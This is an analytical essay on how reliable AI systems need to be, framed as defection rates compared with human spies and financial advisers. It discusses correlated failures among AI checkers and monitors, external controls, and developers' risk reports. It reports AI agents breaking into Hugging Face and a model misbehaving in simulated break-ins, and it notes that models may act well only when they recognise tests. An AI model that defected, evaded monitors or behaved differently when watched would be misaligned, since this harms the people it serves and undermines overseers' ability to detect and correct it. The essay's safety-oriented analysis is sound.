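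Repeated testing is probably the largest advantage AI developers have at present, at least for models that don't recognise the tests. Although nobody can watch a nurse for 75,000 years, a developer can run 75,000 short tests of a model fairly quickly.

Retraining gives developers a power over a model's motives that employers don't have over their employees'. A firm that catches its bookkeeper stealing can fire her or watch her more closely, but it can't make her honest. Anthropic's advice training seems to have made a comparable change in a model. But developers can correct only the faults they know about, and a model might behave well in training so that they leave its motives alone. A retrained model is also partly a new helper, so its earlier good record counts for less.

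### Supervisors who can't judge the work

All of these advantages depend on people who can tell good behaviour from bad. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, therefore focuses on the supervisors. They say AI lacks the social norms and institutions that make it "tolerably safe" to delegate to people. Training depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished model, and they think researchers know too little about how good that judgement is.

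They name five weaknesses in human oversight of AI. People's judgements are biased and change with the context, and people disagree about values. People also have too little time and attention for the amount of work an AI produces. They find it hard to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances, and they often lack the expertise to verify an answer.

Financial advice shows how these weaknesses can hurt a principal. A client who can't judge an investment may prefer an adviser who sounds confident and agrees with her. If she were training him, she would reward him for both. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) notes that AI systems often tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true.

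The same paper observes that people hold each other accountable, whereas developers usually treat alignment as fitting an AI to a fixed human target. An employee can complain about an unfair manager, or leave. Employees may also steal more when their employer treats them badly, as the manufacturer's troubled takeover suggested. Whether anything similar is true of AI is an open question.

Institutions also solve part of the problem for human helpers by finding a supervisor who understands the work. Minnesota's auditors can check a conservator's accounts on behalf of a client with a brain injury because they know what ordinary spending looks like. If an AI's work is beyond every human expert, the auditor will probably have to be another AI, and someone will have to decide whether to trust that auditor.

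## Turning human defection rates into a target for AI

Anyone deciding whether to trust an AI auditor, or any other AI helper, needs a trustworthiness target, which is the highest acceptable defection rate for an AI in that role. Many people would set the target at the trustworthiness of a good employee, which varies widely by profession. American clearance holders have one known case of spying per three million years of service, while financial advisers have one recorded case of misconduct per 167 years, a rate about 18,000 times as high. After choosing a profession for comparison, a principal still has to settle the unit of work, the number of AIs and how much harm one defection would do.

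### From years of service to decisions

A year is an awkward unit for AI, which can do far more in a year than a person can. Decisions are easier to compare. Suppose a clearance holder makes 46 decisions a day in which they could misuse their access, roughly one every ten minutes, and works 250 days a year. That makes 11,500 consequential decisions a year, so:

3 million × 11,500 = 34.5 billion

An AI would match the known spying rate if it turned against its principal about once in 35 billion decisions, and the advisers' rate if it did so once in 1.9 million.

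The figure of 11,500 is an assumption, and if the real number were a tenth of that, both rates per decision would be ten times higher. The conversion also counts each spy as one bad decision. John Walker sold Navy codes for 17 years, so disloyal decisions must be more common than one in 35 billion. Developers would face the same problem if one copy of a model stole something every day for a month, because they could count that as one defection or thirty.

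The choice of unit matters most when an AI works faster than people. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while an AI can work all 8,760. If it also works ten times as fast, it makes about 44 times as many decisions. An AI that matched the spying rate per decision would defect once in 68,000 years. To match the rate per year, it would have to be 44 times as reliable in each decision. The rate per decision seems fairer for comparing the AI with the people it replaces, since the same work would have taken 44 of them.

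### Ten million AI workers

Suppose 10 million AI workers each do as much as one person and match the known spying rate:

10 million ÷ 3 million = 3.3 defections a year

If nine in ten human cases stay hidden, the true human rate is ten times the known rate, and AI workers that matched it would defect 33 times a year. At the advisers' rate of recorded misconduct, they would defect 60,000 times a year.

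Three a year may sound alarming, but the United States already has about 1.4 known new spies a year among its clearance holders. A single firm with far fewer AI workers might never see a defection. If each worker defects in a given year with probability p, the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. The chance that none of n independent workers defects is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one defection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

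| AI workers | Known spying rate | Spying rate if nine in ten are hidden | Adviser misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 28% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 10 million | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If AI workers were as faithful as security clearance holders, a firm with 100 of them could reasonably ignore the risk of a defection, but the developer that supplied all 10 million would have to plan for one nearly every year.

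### When two checkers fail together

The formula assumes that one worker's defection doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is wrong when many helpers fail at once from a shared cause. Such correlated failure matters most when one helper is supposed to check another.

Suppose two checkers each miss a bad action with probability p. Their correlation, r, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two checkers with the same failure rate, statisticians define it as:

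r = (chance that both fail − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Rearranging this gives:

chance that both fail = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each checker misses 1 bad action in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.77 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.001 between two AI checkers' failures, far too small for most studies to detect, doubles the risk that both miss a bad action, compared with independent failures. At 0.5, the second checker misses about half of what the first one misses, so adding it only halves the risk. A more careless checker would be much more useful if it failed for unrelated reasons. For example, if a human reviewer independently missed 1 bad action in 100, the reviewer and one AI would both miss only 1 in 100,000.

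Models from different companies are less independent than a principal might hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. These models are old, and the method probably exaggerates the correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time. Still, the gap between the models and human forecasters is large.

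Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. This supports Martin and Mercer's advice to use checkers from different companies.

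Taking a vote among models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Some of the 15 may have been weak, but random guessing wouldn't make them agree on a wrong answer so often. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, so the models did differ, but a principal who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which one to believe.

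All of these studies measured honest mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly deliberate defections are correlated across companies' models, and that correlation could be higher or lower than the one for honest mistakes.

### Copies of one model

A second copy of the same model is the weakest checker. Suppose that 1 task in 800 contains a situation in which a model misbehaves 80 per cent of the time, as Claude Mythos 5 did when Anthropic simulated one of the July break-ins, and that the model behaves well in all the others. Each copy then fails in 1 task in 1,000. If one copy does the task and another checks it in the same situation, the chance that both fail is:

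1/800 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 in 1,250

This corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, and the second copy has removed only a fifth of the risk.

Correlation bunches defections together without changing their average number. If 10 million perfectly correlated copies matched the known spying rate, all of them would defect together about once every three million years, and there would almost certainly be no defection in the next thousand years. If they defected in groups of 10,000 instead, perhaps because each group received the same faulty instructions, a group would defect about once every 3,000 years. Human spies sometimes recruit relatives and friends, as Walker did, but the espionage records contain nothing like 10,000 clerks defecting at once.

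BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in could look like a rare event if it is counted as one incident, but counting each agent separately gives 700 defections, as many as 10 million AI workers would produce in 210 years at the known spying rate.

### How many clean trials are enough

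A developer who wants to show that a model meets a target can test it many times and see whether it ever defects. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no defections in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so:

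p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 clean trials rule out a rate above about 1 in 100.

To match the known spying rate, 3 ÷ n must equal 1 in 3 million, so the test needs 9 million trial-years without a defection, or about 100 billion decisions. A single defection would raise the requirement to about 14 million trial-years. Matching the advisers' rate would take only 500 trial-years without a defection, or fewer than 6 million decisions, which a developer could manage.

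Anthropic's search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts. If we guess that each contained 20 consequential decisions, that amounts to about 840,000 worker-years, less than a tenth of the 9 million worker-years, and the search did find some break-ins. Ten million AI workers in real jobs would accumulate 9 million years in 11 months, but by then their principals would already have trusted them with real secrets.

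### Why the trials may not resemble the job

The rule of three works only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. A developer could write 1,000 test scenarios and run each one 9,000 times, for 9 million trials. If the model never defected, that would be strong evidence about those 1,000 scenarios and much weaker evidence about any others. Suppose 1 real situation in 1,000 would make the model defect every time. Even if the developer had drawn the scenarios at random from real work, there would be a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) that none was of that kind, however many times each one was run.

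Enemies also look for the situations that testers miss. A foreign intelligence service can't make a clerk a thousand different offers without alarming someone. But if it can get a copy of the model its target uses, it can try a million approaches in private and send only the one that works. A defection rate measured in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a situation an attacker has chosen.

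A clean record is weaker still if the model can recognise tests, or if its developer has updated it since.

### Targets that depend on the harm

A principal who cares only about average losses can multiply the defection rate by the harm per defection. If a case of adviser misconduct costs $40,000, the median settlement, the average loss is about $240 per adviser per year. If a spy does $1 billion of damage (a made-up figure), the average loss is about $330 per clearance holder per year. The two defection rates differ by a factor of 18,000, but the average losses are similar. A sensible target therefore depends on how much harm the helper could do.

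Aviation regulators set stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. American and European guidance limits airliner system failures that would probably kill everyone on board to about one per billion flight hours. The limit is one per 10 million hours for failures that might kill a few people, and one per 100,000 hours for failures that make the crew's work significantly harder.

Regulators calculated the aviation limit of one in a billion from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators took this as the limit for a new aircraft and divided it among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each. Known spying by clearance holders is rarer than that, at one case per 6 billion working hours. If nine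 in ten cases stay hidden, the rate is one per 600 million hours, slightly above the aviation limit.

Manufacturers can't fly an aircraft for billions of hours to prove that it is safe. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail, combine the figures, and design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. This method relies on the parts failing for separate reasons, but copies of an AI model don't fail for separate reasons. For software errors, aviation guidance requires more rigorous development and checking where an error would do more harm, rather than a calculated probability. AI is more like software than a hydraulic pump, so a numerical target may be less useful for AI than it seems.

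Nuclear regulators also grade risks by severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radiation per 100,000. The US has just over 90 reactors, so the first benchmark would allow about one damaged core a century.

The same method would give AI a separate target for each kind of harm. In this example, a society chooses how many defections it would tolerate from 10 million AI workers, and the numbers in the second column are invented:

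| Harm from one defection | Tolerable number | Highest yearly rate per worker | Clean trial-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false police tip that nobody acts on | 100,000 a year | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| A client loses $40,000 | 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A hostile state gets a vital military secret | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Thousands of people die | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

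Human advisers would miss the target for lost savings by a factor of 60, and people with security clearances would miss the target for secrets by a factor of 33, even counting only known spies. No amount of testing could show that the last target had been met. An organisation could meet it only by ensuring that no single AI has the means to kill thousands of people.

### What developers and governments had promised by late 2026

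No major developer or government seems to have published a maximum defection rate for AI. Anthropic has come closest to stating the risk regularly, but in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) judged the overall risk still "very low" but higher than for earlier models, and admitted to errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't consider these errors a significant danger at that level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

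By August the rating for high-stakes settings had risen to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The ratings show that the risk went up but not by how much. They also differ from a defection rate because they leave out petty misconduct, and because the threat Anthropic described in another report includes innocent mistakes as well as deliberate sabotage.

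Ratings in words are particularly hard to combine. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, reconstructs Anthropic's reasoning as several kinds of risk, each the product of three terms rated from "high" to "very low". Three "low" terms multiply to 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 1 in 10, but to 1 in a billion if it means 1 in 1,000. Anthropic may well be right not to invent numbers it can't support, but without them an outsider can't tell whether a risk rated "low" is acceptable.

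Anthropic does let outsiders check its reasoning. METR reviewed the 2025 report, and the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules for later risk reports and their external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the August report disclosed rather alarming information that the company could have withheld.

Microsoft set stricter rules in September, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach of the code counts as a failure, even if the model completes its task (BNN Bloomberg). Models also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft wants the 37-page draft to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety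 concerns mount*).

If the code is read as a target, it sets a defection rate of zero. It is reasonable to give a model that instruction, just as an employer tells staff never to steal, but no finite number of clean trials can prove that the model meets it. Microsoft would still have to decide how many breaches in testing should stop a release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer "reliably" direct, modify or shut it down, but it also gives no number for "reliably".

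Other developers also describe the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October, organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that the model's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

Governments have defined the severity of AI catastrophes more clearly than their acceptable probability. California's 2025 law on advanced AI counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident, including one in which a model evades human control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law requires large developers to explain how they assess such risks, but sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and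 robustness in high-risk systems.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would rather limit what a model can do than rely on its good behaviour. He thinks the most trustworthy system is the one that lets people "trust the model the least". *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) proposes treating every advanced model as an insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Controls on its access should sit outside the model, where it can't change them, and its actions should leave records it can't alter. An authorised person should be able to stop it mid-task, and no model should verify its own work.

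This proposal makes the target easier to meet. If outside controls stop 99 defections in 100, a model can defect 100 times as often for the same harm. But the controls have to be working, and they can fail without a model defeating them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Nadella also wants several models to check one another, but he warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", and the studies of shared errors are another reason not to rely on it.

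### Why an AI might need to be more reliable than people

The large number of AIs that could be deployed is, by itself, a weak reason to demand more of AI than of humans. At the recorded rate, ten million human advisers would also commit 60,000 acts of misconduct a year, so replacing them with equally honest AIs would leave clients no worse off. The number of AIs matters more if cheap AI leads people to delegate work that nobody did before, because the AIs' defections would then add to the human ones.

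A better reason to set a lower target for AI is that its defections may be correlated. A bank can survive a few dishonest clerks a year, but it might not survive every clerk emptying the accounts on the same morning. Insurance, audits and police all depend on betrayals happening a few at a time. An AI's speed and wide access also let it do more damage in each defection. If each defection does 100 times the harm, the rate has to be 100 times lower just to keep the average loss the same.

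Developers' ability to retrain a model also supports a stricter standard. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even if a workplace is already safer than most. By that principle, a developer who could cut defections tenfold with modest extra training should do so, even if the model is already more honest than the average adviser.

### Why a lower standard might be enough

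Waiting for a very reliable AI does harm if the people it would replace are less reliable. Suppose an AI adviser would cheat once in 1,000 years of work, which is a sixth of the recorded human rate but 3,000 times the rate of known spying. Ten million of these AI advisers would cheat 10,000 times a year, compared with 60,000 times for the same number of humans. Waiting until AI matched the spying rate would leave clients with an extra 50,000 cases of cheating each year.

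Many defections are also easy to reverse. A shop that gives an AI control of refunds can cap each payment, keep a complete log and correct mistakes the next day. About 1 retail employee in 37 admits to taking or borrowing money in a year, so a shop would have little reason to reject an AI that did so once in 1,000 years of work. Its developer could support a rate that low with 3,000 trial-years in which the AI took no money, instead of 9 million.

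Copies also have an advantage, because when a developer finds out why one copy misbehaved, it can retrain the model and correct every copy. Sacking one dishonest cashier doesn't make the others honest. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash and regulators then changed the whole fleet. This is a good reason to tolerate small failures that people notice quickly, but not a defection that stays hidden for thirty years or one that leaves nobody able to retrain the model.
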